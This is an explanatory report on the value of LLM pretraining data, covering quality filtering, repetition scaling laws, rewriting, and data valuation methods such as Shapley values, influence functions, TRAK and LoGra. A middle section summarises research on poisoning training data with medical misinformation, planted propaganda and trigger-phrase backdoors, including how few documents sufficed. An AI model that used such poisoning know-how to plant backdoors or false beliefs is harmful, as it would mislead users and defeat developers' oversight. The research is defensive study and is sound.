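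Niklaus and colleagues found that rewriting low-quality pages worked about as well as rewriting good ones, provided the original text in the other half of the training data was good. A rewriting model with one billion parameters also did at least as well as one with 27 billion. The comparison leaves out the cost of rewriting, which is lower with a small model.

### Why the best filter depends on the budget

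A strict filter can leave a developer with too little text. *Recycling the Web* (2025) includes experiments with a pool of 72 billion tokens and a training budget of 28.8 billion. Keeping the best 10% of that pool leaves 7.2 billion tokens, so training would take four passes over them. With the same pool and ten times the budget, it would take 40 passes.

Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, separated the benefit of quality from the harm of repetition. They scored web documents with a classifier and trained models of about 100 million parameters on ordinary web text mixed with text from one quality band. When they cut every band to the same size, the top 1% of documents always gave the lowest loss.

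With the bands at their natural sizes, the top 1% contained only 26 million tokens and soon lost its advantage. Documents between the 95th and 99th percentiles did best for the first five billion tokens of training, then the larger band between the 90th and 99th percentiles overtook them. By 30 billion tokens, training on the larger band gave a loss of 2.33, compared with 2.80 for the top 1%. When the researchers started with ten times as much text in each band, the 95th-to-99th percentile band stayed ahead of the 90th-to-99th throughout. These results are more striking because the researchers tested on the text used to train the classifier, which ought to favour strict filtering.

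Mohri and colleagues tested how filtering affects models when computing is almost unlimited. They took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, applied five filters, and trained models on the unfiltered text and each filtered version for as many passes as helped. A model with 15 million parameters did better on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best on the unfiltered text. DataComp-LM's filter was at a severe disadvantage in this experiment because it left only about 14 million tokens, but a much looser filter that kept half of the text also did worse than no filtering.

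Mohri and colleagues predict that, for the whole of Common Crawl, training on unfiltered text will start to outperform moderately strict filtering at about 10^30 operations. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 they cite as an estimate for the largest known pretraining runs, so filtering is still worthwhile at present levels of compute. Their prediction extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool of 240 trillion. They also expect plausible falsehoods to do harm at any level of compute.

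A filter's value to a developer depends on how much text and computing power the developer has. A small company that trains briefly can train on the best text alone and may pay well for it. A large company will run out of that text and have to either repeat it or use lower-quality text.

### How often can a developer reuse good text?

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trained small models for one to 16 passes over the same text and worked out how much fresh text would have given the same loss in a single pass. If two passes over one billion tokens match one pass over 1.9 billion fresh tokens, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

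In Chai and Xiong's main experiment, a second pass over the same text was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as fresh text. The average repeated token fell to half the value of a fresh one after four or five passes in runs with up to 20 training tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in runs with 300. Too much repetition made models worse, and about a quarter of the runs that could be compared with a single pass over the same text ended with a higher loss.

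Developers usually repeat only their scarce text and mix it with plenty of fresh web pages. Sedova and colleagues developed a scaling law for this case from more than 2,000 training runs. Let D_total be all the tokens in training, D_scarce the number of different tokens in the scarce source, and h the share of training that the source takes up. The model then reads the source r times, where

r = h × D_total / D_scarce.

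The source contributes

D_scarce × [1 + R(1 − e^(−(r−1)/R))]

effective tokens, where R is a fitted constant that determines how quickly repeats lose value. With R = 10, a figure chosen only for illustration, five passes are worth 4.3 passes over fresh text and 20 passes are worth 9.5. No number of passes can be worth more than 11.

The law multiplies this contribution by τ, the value of a scarce token relative to an ordinary one, and adds the fresh web tokens to get the total, D_eff. For a model of fixed size, the loss on the scarce subject is then

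L = E + B/D_eff^b + ch,

where E now includes the loss from the model's limited size and ch is a penalty that rises with the share of training spent on one source. Fresh web tokens never lose value in this formula, so the total keeps growing after the scarce text has little left to teach.

Sedova and colleagues estimate that a developer can usefully train on scarce text 15 to 20 times in such a mixture, compared with the usual guideline of about four passes when all the data is repeated. The best number of passes rises with the training budget and falls as the scarce source gets larger. Their models had at most 805 million parameters, so the estimate may not hold for commercial systems. The law is also only a rough guide to the best mixture. Choosing mixtures with it wasted a median of 26% of the training tokens, compared with the best mixture in the experiments.

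*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found much lower limits on repetition. The team mixed web pages with mathematics, code, Wikipedia or medical text, and made between one and seven passes over the specialised text. Mathematics did best with about five passes and the other subjects with fewer. At five passes, the repeated text made up at least an eighth of the training. In Sedova and colleagues' experiments with their smallest German collection, the best share for the repeated text was between 1.9% and 9.5%. The larger proportion of fresh text may have kept the Sedova team's models from memorising the repeated text, though Li and colleagues found that the amount of scarce text made little difference within the range they tested.

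The teams also got different results on which text can be repeated usefully. Li and colleagues found that the subjects with the lowest loss benefited from the most passes, whereas Chai and Xiong found that performance deteriorated faster when they repeated more predictable sources. These results may not conflict, because Chai and Xiong trained on each source alone, without fresh web text.

A buyer that pays a flat fee can train on the text as often as it likes, so how much more it needs to buy depends partly on how many passes are useful. If medical text stops being useful after a few passes, a company building a medical model gets less from each archive and has more reason to license another.

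Developers can rewrite training text instead of repeating it. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, gave models a tenth of the text that their size called for and had a small language model rephrase and reformat it. They rewarded the rewriter for writing clearly, staying faithful to the original, and producing text that the model being trained had not yet learned well. This yielded 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens as repeating the originals. At the two larger model sizes, it also beat training on an equivalent amount of different human text.

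The experiment somewhat overstates the benefit of rewriting. The rewriter had already been trained on far more text than the models in the experiment, and some information from that training may have ended up in the new versions despite the reward for faithfulness. Yu and Xiong also caution that the comparison with fresh human text is not like for like.

### Will good text become more expensive?

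One view is that scarce, high-quality text will earn a growing premium because demand is outrunning supply. The 2022 research led to a rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, so a model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens. Four passes over DataComp-LM's 3.8 trillion filtered tokens would provide only 15.2 trillion. New text is also still more useful than repeated text. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a larger supply of different text consistently lowered the loss.

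The scaling law gives little reason to pay a premium for good text in general. When the stock of text grows tenfold, an additional token becomes about a nineteenth as useful, so the price per token can rise only if developers come to value the same reduction in loss more than 19 times as highly. That could happen if better models earn far more money, but scarcity alone doesn't guarantee it.

The argument works better for specialised subjects. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, assume that sources share common skills, such as grammar and simple arithmetic, and differ in rare ones. If that is right, a buyer who already has trillions of web tokens would gain almost nothing from another newspaper's grammar, but those tokens would do little to replace a manual on an obscure disease.

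Some sources may be worth more together than separately. *When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that adding a second source can make the loss on a subject fall faster than it would with either source alone. This happens only for certain combinations of content and relative size.

The opposing view is that filtering, rewriting and synthetic data make most individual sources replaceable. With the 2022 constants, adding an archive of one billion tokens to a stock of ten trillion lowers the loss by about 0.000003. If every token in the archive were worth ten ordinary ones, the reduction would still be 0.00003, too small for a developer to notice.

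Rewritten text is already widely used as a cheap replacement for better data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports that it makes up 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nemotron-CC, a public collection from NVIDIA. *RePro* (2025) describes an earlier method from Yu and Xiong that kept 77.2% of its benefit when they rewrote only the lower-quality pages.

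Rewriting can also help a seller. If an archive is the only source on a subject, rewriting lets the buyer get more out of it, which raises the most the buyer would pay. Rewriting also does not replace new reporting, because it adds no facts.

The two views predict different prices. If scarcity dominates, owners should earn more from the same archive each time they renew a training licence, prices for specialised text should rise faster than those for general prose, and buyers should pay extra to keep rare sources from competitors. If replacement dominates, the price of training on general prose should fall towards the cost of filtering and rewriting free pages. Buyers would still pay for new facts, the right to show articles to users, and legal safety.

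The move since 2024 from archives to live access fits the second prediction, but the *Bartz* ruling on training could also have caused it. A cleaner test would be the renewal of a training licence for the same archive, with no display rights or legal claims attached.

The experiments suggest that general prose is replaceable and that rare or new information is worth paying more for. The higher price would not necessarily reflect accuracy. The only manual on an obscure disease could sell for a high price even if its doses were wrong, unless the buyer checked them.

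## How do errors and harmful material in training data affect a model?

Training on a medical manual with the wrong doses would hardly change a model's loss. The loss is an average over a large body of test text, and very little of that text concerns the dose of any one drug. A model can therefore get worse at a few important questions while its average loss stays almost the same.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how the average responds to corrupted text. They trained pairs of models that differed only in the corrupted share of their training text, ε, and compared their perplexity on clean text. Perplexity is the loss on another scale, roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to choose between. The relative increase, Δ, followed a power law:

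Δ ≈ C × ε^a.

C and a varied with the size of the model and the length of training. Standard theories predict an exponent of 2, because a trained model is near a minimum of the loss, where small changes to its parameters raise the loss very little. With an exponent of 2, corrupting 0.001% of the text would do a millionth as much damage to the average as corrupting 1%. The measured exponents were not whole numbers, so the true ratio differs, but even an exponent of 1 would make it a thousandth.

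In Halder and colleagues' mathematical model, rare examples carry much of the useful information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples keeps out corruption but loses some of that information. A filter that rejects anything unusual would involve a similar trade-off.

### Medical misinformation

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does harm to replace 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a public collection of training text, with medical misinformation written by AI. The misinformation included a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system that ran the research.

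Models trained on the altered text were more likely to repeat medical errors, yet they did as well as clean models on the public tests researchers normally use for medical AI. In one experiment described in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation made up one million of 100 billion training tokens, and harmful content increased by 4.8%.

That increase is modest, and text written to mislead is probably more harmful than the ordinary mistakes in a carelessly compiled archive. The unchanged test scores matter more for pricing, because a buyer who valued data by those scores would have paid as much for the poisoned collection as for the clean one.

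Alber and colleagues also built a screen that compares a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. It caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and about four in five of its alarms were correct, judging by the other accuracy figure they report. The screen works only if somebody has already checked the relationships in the database, so reliable medical data can be worth buying even for a company that never trains on it.

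### Does the share or the number of bad documents matter?

A 0.001% share of Olmo 3's pretraining text would be 59 million tokens, or about 119,000 articles as long as the ones on vaccines. A bigger collection gives some protection if harm depends on the share of bad text, but if it depends on the number of bad documents, a few thousand might be enough to cause harm at any scale.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports a joint project between Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The researchers trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using more text for the larger models, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. The documents taught the models a backdoor, which is a hidden response that only a particular phrase sets off. Here the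 response was gibberish.

At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. Those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens for the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.0035% for the smallest model. The pattern was the same in post-training, where increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

A backdoor is in one respect easier to teach a model than an ordinary false belief, because its trigger phrase is so unusual that nothing in the clean text contradicts the trained response. But a false claim about vaccines competes with many true ones, and a larger collection contains more true claims. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training, but further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

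*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) covers a case closer to ordinary misinformation, in which planted text favours one of two rivals and there is no trigger. A model with 65 million parameters preferred the favoured rival 55.3% of the time after clean training, 58.3% when planted text made up 0.001% of the tokens, and 73.9% at 0.1%. Post-training reduced this shift to about 40% of its original size in the smallest model and to less than 15% in models with 709 million parameters or more.

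### Can later training correct a false belief?

Developers might not need to check their sources if they could correct any errors afterwards. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) trained eight models on false statements about capital cities, such as that the capital of France is Berlin, and matching models on the true statements. A program with fixed rules then had to pick the right capital from eight cities by asking one of the models seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was one of four named cities. Because the rules never changed, any difference in the program's choices had to come from the model's answers.

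When Tian and Rizoiu tested the capitals directly, the models trained on false capitals preferred the false one at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, the program chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with a truthfully trained model. But its accuracy fell by 3.3 to 26.4 points, because a mixture of true and false answers often led it to a third city. The largest drop was with Google's Gemma 2, from 88.1% to 61.7%. The damage again barely showed on a general test of 14,042 questions, where one model trained on false capitals scored 0.31 points below its truthfully trained counterpart, a difference that could be due to chance.

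Tian and Rizoiu then trained misled models on the correct capitals. When the false statements had originally replaced the true ones, the corrected models preferred the right capital at least 96.4% of the time, but their accuracy in the game was 10.8%, slightly worse than random guessing. Models never trained on the false statements scored 88.4% after the same extra training. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, the corrected models scored 82.7% and did not differ consistently from the clean models.

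This evidence is limited because the correction results come from a single small model. The extra training lowered two other models' scores in the game even when they had not first been trained on errors. If the pattern holds more widely, errors are hardest to repair when the training data doesn't also include the correct version. That could easily happen with a rare subject that only one source covers.

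Tian and Rizoiu also studied real misinformation about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested 183 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, while models trained on corrected posts did so in 3 of 36. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183.

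Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording in the posts separately to find out which led to the false claim. Passages with the correct number, 24, but the phrase "arrests for arson" led to it in 58.3% of answers. Passages with the wrong number but accurate wording never led to it. A publisher or buyer who checks only the figures in an article could therefore miss the wording that misleads the model.

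### Facts that appear only once

Models make things up even when all their training text is true. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved that this has a statistical cause. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the proof to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know".

The proof concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A model cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's, so if the date is missing from its training text, it can only guess. To estimate how often this will happen, Kalai and colleagues use a method devised by Alan Turing. It takes the share of observations that occurred exactly once as an estimate of the chance that the next observation will be new, because many things seen only once suggest that many more have not been seen at all.

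Let N be the number of statements about birthdays in the training text, and let s be the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by N. With at least 99% probability, the share of birthday questions that a pretrained model gets wrong is at least

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where m is the number of possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities are from the true frequencies. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small.

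Imagine a collection with 100 million statements about birthdays, 20 million of which are the only mention of that person's date. Then s is 0.2, and each question has 364 wrong answers. For a perfectly calibrated model, the minimum error rate is

0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18.

So the model will get at least 18% of such questions wrong, even though every statement it learned from was true. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1% in this example, so the 18% minimum could not be raised much. The theorem is useful only for large collections. With 10,000 statements, the third term alone would be about 0.9, and the formula would not give a meaningful minimum.

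Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. The experiment with invented facts suggests that real models may need more than two mentions of a fact.

The rate s describes a whole collection, so it cannot measure the value of a single document. Adding a document that gives an unknown person's birthday can raise s, because that fact appears only once, even though the collection now contains more information.

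A developer can also reduce false answers without buying data, by training the model to answer "I don't know" when its confidence is low. The minimum error rate applies to pretrained models that imitate their training text, and a model that declines to answer can avoid it. But Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", so even a wild guess had a better expected score. They propose stating a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a 90% threshold, a wrong answer would lose nine points, so guessing a birthday at random would lose almost nine on average.

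Such training substitutes for rare data if the buyer only wants fewer false statements, but it doesn't help a doctor who needs to know the right dose.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Accurate text can also do harm. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone develop a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without the documents their filters flagged, then tested the models on related knowledge that is not itself dangerous.

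The strictest filter removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models knew much less about the targeted subjects and showed no loss of ability in unrelated ones. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the safeguards added after training could withstand.

A more selective version of the filter, which used a small classifier to review the documents that a keyword search had flagged, took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. It ran for about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour.

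However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was supplied with the question, so filtering does not protect a system that can look things up. Training models on deliberately false biology, in an attempt to make them wrong as well as ignorant, showed no convincing benefit over filtering alone.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested how the effect of filtering changes with scale, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering worked better on larger ones. At the largest size, removing whole documents left a model about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation. Removing only the medical words and passages left it about as good as an unfiltered model trained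 with one seven-thousandth of the computation, and did less damage to its knowledge of ordinary biology than removing whole documents did.

Whether the text that Rathi and Radford removed helps or harms a model depends on what the model is for. For a company building an assistant for doctors, it would be some of the most valuable text available.

### Can toxic text make a model easier to control?

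Developers commonly remove abusive text before training. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that keeping some of it can make the final model less abusive. They trained models with about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text and added increasing amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts, up to 25% of the training data.

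As expected, the pretrained models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text rose. The team then applied steering, which means finding the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to toxicity and shifting the model away from it as it writes. After steering, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than those trained only on clean text, but toxicity rose again when there was too much 4chan text.

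Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more separately from other concepts, so steering can suppress it with less damage to the model's other abilities. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity identified toxic text more accurately when the models had been trained on 4chan, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. The models trained on the most 4chan text had also trained on 28% more text overall, which may explain some of the improvement in their general ability.

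Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Detoxification for LLM*, arguing that later corrections cannot completely suppress what a model has learned. They propose rewriting toxic passages before training while preserving their meaning. Rathi and Radford's results also weaken the case for keeping harmful text. Their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones, although they had far less medical knowledge. The two findings can both be right, since a model may need examples of abuse to recognise an abusive tone but may be able to recognise a medical question without that knowledge.

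No one seems to have directly replicated the 4chan experiment yet, and one result from small models is a weak reason to pay for toxic text. But other research supports the broader point that developers should judge pretraining data by how the finished model performs. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models trained on either safety-related text or ordinary web text near the end of pretraining, then given the same later training. On one set of unsafe requests, a measure of how much later training erodes the model's refusals fell from 51.2 with web text to 35.3 with a single pass over 219 million tokens of safety text. A developer who tested only the pretrained models could have missed this benefit.

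### When data is worth less than nothing

In the scaling laws, every additional token lowers the loss or, at worst, leaves it unchanged. The experiments with false and dangerous text show that a source can also make a model worse, so that even a free source can have negative value to the buyer.

Let b be the benefit of a source when nothing is wrong with it, q the chance that it contains a serious fault, and H the cost to the buyer if the fault gets into the model. The expected value of the source is then

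b − qH.

Suppose an archive of drug information would bring a developer $10,000 in benefits but has a 2% chance of containing an error that would cost $1 million in recalls and lawsuits. The expected loss from the error is $20,000, which exceeds the benefits by $10,000, so the developer should leave the archive out.

Now suppose someone offers to check the archive and would find such an error 80% of the time. The archive would pass the check 98.4% of the time, and the chance of an undetected error would fall to 0.4%. Its expected value would become

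0.984 × $10,000 − 0.004 × $1,000,000 = $5,840.

The developer could pay up to $5,840 for the check, even though checking adds no text and may leave the existing text unchanged. If the publisher does the checking, every other buyer can benefit from it too.

Checking data for errors is most valuable when mistakes can do serious harm and few other sources cover the subject, as with doses for a rare disease. A wrong score in a football report does little harm, and the correct one probably appears elsewhere in the training data.

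Small suppliers are at a disadvantage. The 250 documents that created a backdoor contained about 420,000 tokens, but the same amount of good text would be far too little to lower a model's loss noticeably. If vetting a new supplier costs even a few hundred dollars, a developer has little reason to accept a small collection of ordinary text, however carefully prepared.

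## Can one source's contribution to a trained model be measured?

The most direct way to value a source is to train one model with it and another without it, then compare the two. Most data valuation methods are designed to give a similar answer with less computation. But the answer depends on which other sources the developer has and how the developer scores the models, so a change in either can change who gets paid.

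### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

A utility function, v, gives a score to the model that results from training on a set of sources. The score might be the percentage of medical questions the model answers correctly. If S is a set of sources and i is a source outside it, the marginal contribution of i to S is the change in the score when the developer adds i:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

The leave-one-out value of i is its marginal contribution to all the other sources together. If N is the full set, this is

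v(N) − v(N without i).

The Shapley value comes from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley on dividing the gains of cooperating players. It averages a source's marginal contribution over every order in which the developer could add the sources. For n sources,

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i.

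Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) note in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, or axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the full model's score minus the score of a model trained on no data. Symmetry gives equal values to two sources that always change the score by the same amount. The null player condition gives a value of zero to a source that never changes the score. Linearity means that if a developer adds two scores together, each source's value under the total is the sum of its values under the two scores.

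Suppose a developer has three medical sources. A is a careful reference work, B is a copy of it, and C is a forum with many errors. A model scores 0 with no data, 60 when trained on A, B, or both, and 30 when trained on C alone. Adding C to A, B, or both raises the score to 70, because the forum covers some cases that the reference work leaves out.

| Order in which the developer adds the sources | A adds | B adds | C adds |
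|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 10 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 26.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

The leave-one-out values are 0 for A, 0 for B and 10 for C. A developer who used these values to set payments would pay only the forum, although removing both A and B would lower the score from 70 to 30. The Shapley value avoids this because A gets credit for the orders in which it is added before its copy, B. However, a developer who used Shapley values would still pay the copier as much as the original.

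### Does the score reward reliability?

Now suppose the forum's errors lead to some dangerous answers, so the developer subtracts 20 points whenever C is in the training data. C's marginal contribution falls by 20 in every order, so its Shapley value becomes −3.3. The values of A and B stay the same. Because Shapley values are linear, the developer could report C's value in two parts, 16.7 for answering questions and −20 for safety.

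Both versions of the example use the same sources and models, so only the utility function determines whether the forum's owner is penalized for its unreliability. A developer who relied on ordinary medical tests might impose no penalty, because those tests did not detect the misinformation in Alber and colleagues' experiments.

Depending on the size of the penalty, the Shapley value can be a poor guide to whether a source belongs in the training data. With a penalty of 12 points, C's Shapley value is 4.7, yet removing C would raise the score from 58 to 60. A developer who paid by Shapley value would be paying for a source that makes the model worse. C's value is still positive because the average includes the orders in which C comes first, when an unreliable forum is better than no data. A sensible developer would use leave-one-out values to decide which sources to keep, and Shapley values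 only to divide the payment among them.

Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, worked out what happens when there are many sources. Let n be the size of one source, m the average size of the others, and I the total number of sources. The source's Shapley value is then close to

(n/m) × c × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / I,

where c measures how far the source differs from the rest in ways that affect the score. For a source of average size, the value is about 0.052c among 100 sources and 0.0075c among 1,000. If the score does not respond to accuracy, greater accuracy adds nothing to c. The proof assumes that the score depends on the make-up of the data rather than its quantity, so it leaves out the benefit of having more text.

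### Estimating value without retraining

Exact Shapley values for 20 sources would require training and scoring a model on every possible combination, more than a million (2^20) in all. The developer can instead estimate the values by adding sources in a sample of random orders. *Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how many orders are enough. If adding a source always changes the score by between −10 and 60 points, 656 random orders would put all 20 estimates within 5 points of the exact values with 95% probability, but would still require about 13,000 training runs. Shapley values can also divide credit among documents that a chatbot retrieves for one answer, where trying another combination needs no training.

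Another weakness of retraining is that it involves random choices, such as the order of the documents, so two models trained on the same data differ. In the 2025 version of their paper, Wang, Mittal and colleagues warn that these differences can make Shapley values from retraining highly unstable. The values also describe how a source affects models in general, but the parties to a contract usually care about the one model the company sells.

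Methods that need less computation use gradients. A gradient lists, for each of the model's parameters, how the loss on a particular text would change if that parameter changed slightly. Developers already calculate gradients during training. When the gradients of a training document and a test question point in similar directions, learning from the document improves the model's prediction of the answer.

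#### Influence functions

An influence function estimates leave-one-out value from gradients. Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, write it as

influence = g_test × H⁻¹ × g_train.

The gradient of the training document, g_train, shows which way the document pushes the parameters. The Hessian, H, describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradients change as the parameters move. Multiplying g_train by the inverse of H gives an estimate of how the final parameters would differ without the document. Multiplying that result by g_test, the gradient of the test question, gives an estimate of how the model's performance on the question would change.

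A full Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a model with 8 billion parameters would need 6.4 × 10^19 entries, and researchers approximate it instead. Influence functions also assume that the loss is bowl-shaped near the final parameters, which works well for simple statistical models but often badly for neural networks.

#### TRAK

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, replace the network with a simpler model that statisticians already know how to analyse. Their method has five steps:

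1. Approximate the model's output near its final parameters with a straight-line formula.
2. Compress the gradients by multiplying them by a random matrix, which roughly preserves the similarities between them.
3. Estimate each training example's effect with a formula for logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes.
4. Average the estimates over several models, each trained on a random part of the data.
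5. Shrink all the scores towards zero and set the smallest to exactly zero, since most examples barely affect any given answer.

To check the scores, the team trained new models on 100 random halves of the training data, five models for each half. They predicted which halves would give the best results on a particular test example by adding up the scores of the examples in each half. They measured the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, TRAK reached about 0.36. On average, it needed over 100 times less computation than a similarly accurate method that retrains thousands of models.

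TRAK was also more informative than a search for matching text. Park and colleagues removed the training texts that TRAK ranked highest for certain facts, then retrained a language model with 300 million parameters. Its accuracy on those facts fell by 34%, compared with 12% when they instead removed the texts labelled as stating the facts. The model may have combined information from several texts or learned a general pattern, such as how the name of a country relates to the name for its people. A publisher that first reported a fact could therefore receive little credit for a model's knowledge of it, even if the attribution is accurate.

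#### LoGra

Choe and colleagues designed LoGra to make influence functions practical for larger models. In most layers of a network, the gradient is a sum of products of two shorter lists, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the errors at its outputs. LoGra compresses both lists before multiplying them, so it never builds the full gradient. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this reduces the matrix used for compression from 128 terabytes to about one gigabyte.

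The team applied LoGra to Meta's Llama 3 8B and a billion tokens of web text. They estimate that the best earlier method would have needed 11,300 hours on an NVIDIA A100 chip to compare 256 outputs with that text. At their price of $4 an hour, this would cost about $45,000. At the speeds they report for LoGra, preparing the training text would take about 59 hours and the comparison less than two, which would cost about $240 in total. The compressed gradients took up 3.5 terabytes.

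If these costs grew in proportion to the text, covering Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens with a model of the same size would cost about $1.4 million in computing, and storing the results would cost about $5.5 million a year at the price Choe and colleagues give. A large AI company could afford that, so accuracy is probably a bigger obstacle than cost.

Choe and colleagues checked LoGra with up to 1,800 rounds of retraining, but only on two small image classifiers and a version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. LoGra did slightly worse than the earlier method that takes more computation, and better than the other methods that take little. For Llama 3, they could only look at whether the highest-scoring documents resembled the output. Many did, including a scientific article on lucid dreaming that scored highest for an answer about a dream-manipulation product. With a weaker model,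 the top documents often seemed unrelated. The team also assumed but could not confirm that most of the text they were valuing had been in Llama 3's training data.

#### In-Run Data Shapley

Wang and colleagues calculate Shapley values while the model trains. Each batch of documents changes the parameters so little that each document's effect on the test loss is roughly

learning rate × (g_test · g_train),

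where the learning rate sets the size of the update, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, the test gradient is (3, 1), and the learning rate is 0.01. A document with gradient (2, 0) lowers the loss by 0.06, and one with gradient (−1, 1) raises it by 0.02.

Under this approximation, the effects of the documents in a batch add up, so each document's effect is also its Shapley value for that step. The software then sums each document's values over all the steps. A more precise version also accounts for the curvature of the loss and the overlap between documents in the same batch. The simple version added almost no training time, while the precise one roughly doubled training time.

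Wang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 Small and The Pile, with copyrighted text removed. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, about 16% of the documents had negative values under the precise version. When the team removed those documents and retrained, the new model reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps. This is good evidence that the scores can identify bad text in bulk, but it does not test the value given to any one source. The method follows a single training run, so it does not simulate how the rest of training would have gone without a particular document.

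The choice of utility function is especially important in In-Run Data Shapley. When the test text was mathematical, scientific papers received far more than their share of the credit. The value of general web pages was positive for the first few steps, then briefly negative, and finally near zero. A developer who used current medical guidelines as the test text could give more credit to documents that teach current advice. But *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the developer needs the test text before training starts. If regulators withdraw a drug a year later, the original scores will not reflect it. Wang and colleagues suggest saving copies of the model during training so that a developer can estimate new scores afterwards.

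| Method | Largest language model tested | Main cost | Check by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 300 million parameters | Several trained models and their gradients | 500 models per benchmark, each trained on half the data |
| LoGra | 8 billion parameters | 3.5 terabytes of storage per billion tokens | Up to 1,800 rounds, on small models only |
| In-Run Data Shapley | 410 million parameters | Almost no extra training time, or about double for the precise version | Faster training after removing negative documents |

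None of these tests compares the scores with full retraining of a model close in size to the ones companies now sell. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also found that higher influence scores went with lower measured usefulness in several subjects, although its models and datasets were tiny.

The proposed pricing formula can discard information about harm. It starts with a base price per token and adds a premium that depends on a combined value score between 0 and 1. Since the score can't be negative, a buyer would still pay at least the base price for harmful text.

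### What should a copy earn?

In the medical example, A would have a Shapley value of 50 and C a value of 20 if the copy, B, did not exist. Adding B leaves the model's score unchanged but gives the copier 26.7 points, of which 23.3 come from A and 3.3 from C. Owners can also gain by copying their own work, since one who submits both A and B under different names receives 53.3 points instead of 50.

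Zheng and colleagues found the same problem in 100 simulated data markets. The original data's share of the total fell to one half after they added one complete set of copies, and to one third after they added a second set.

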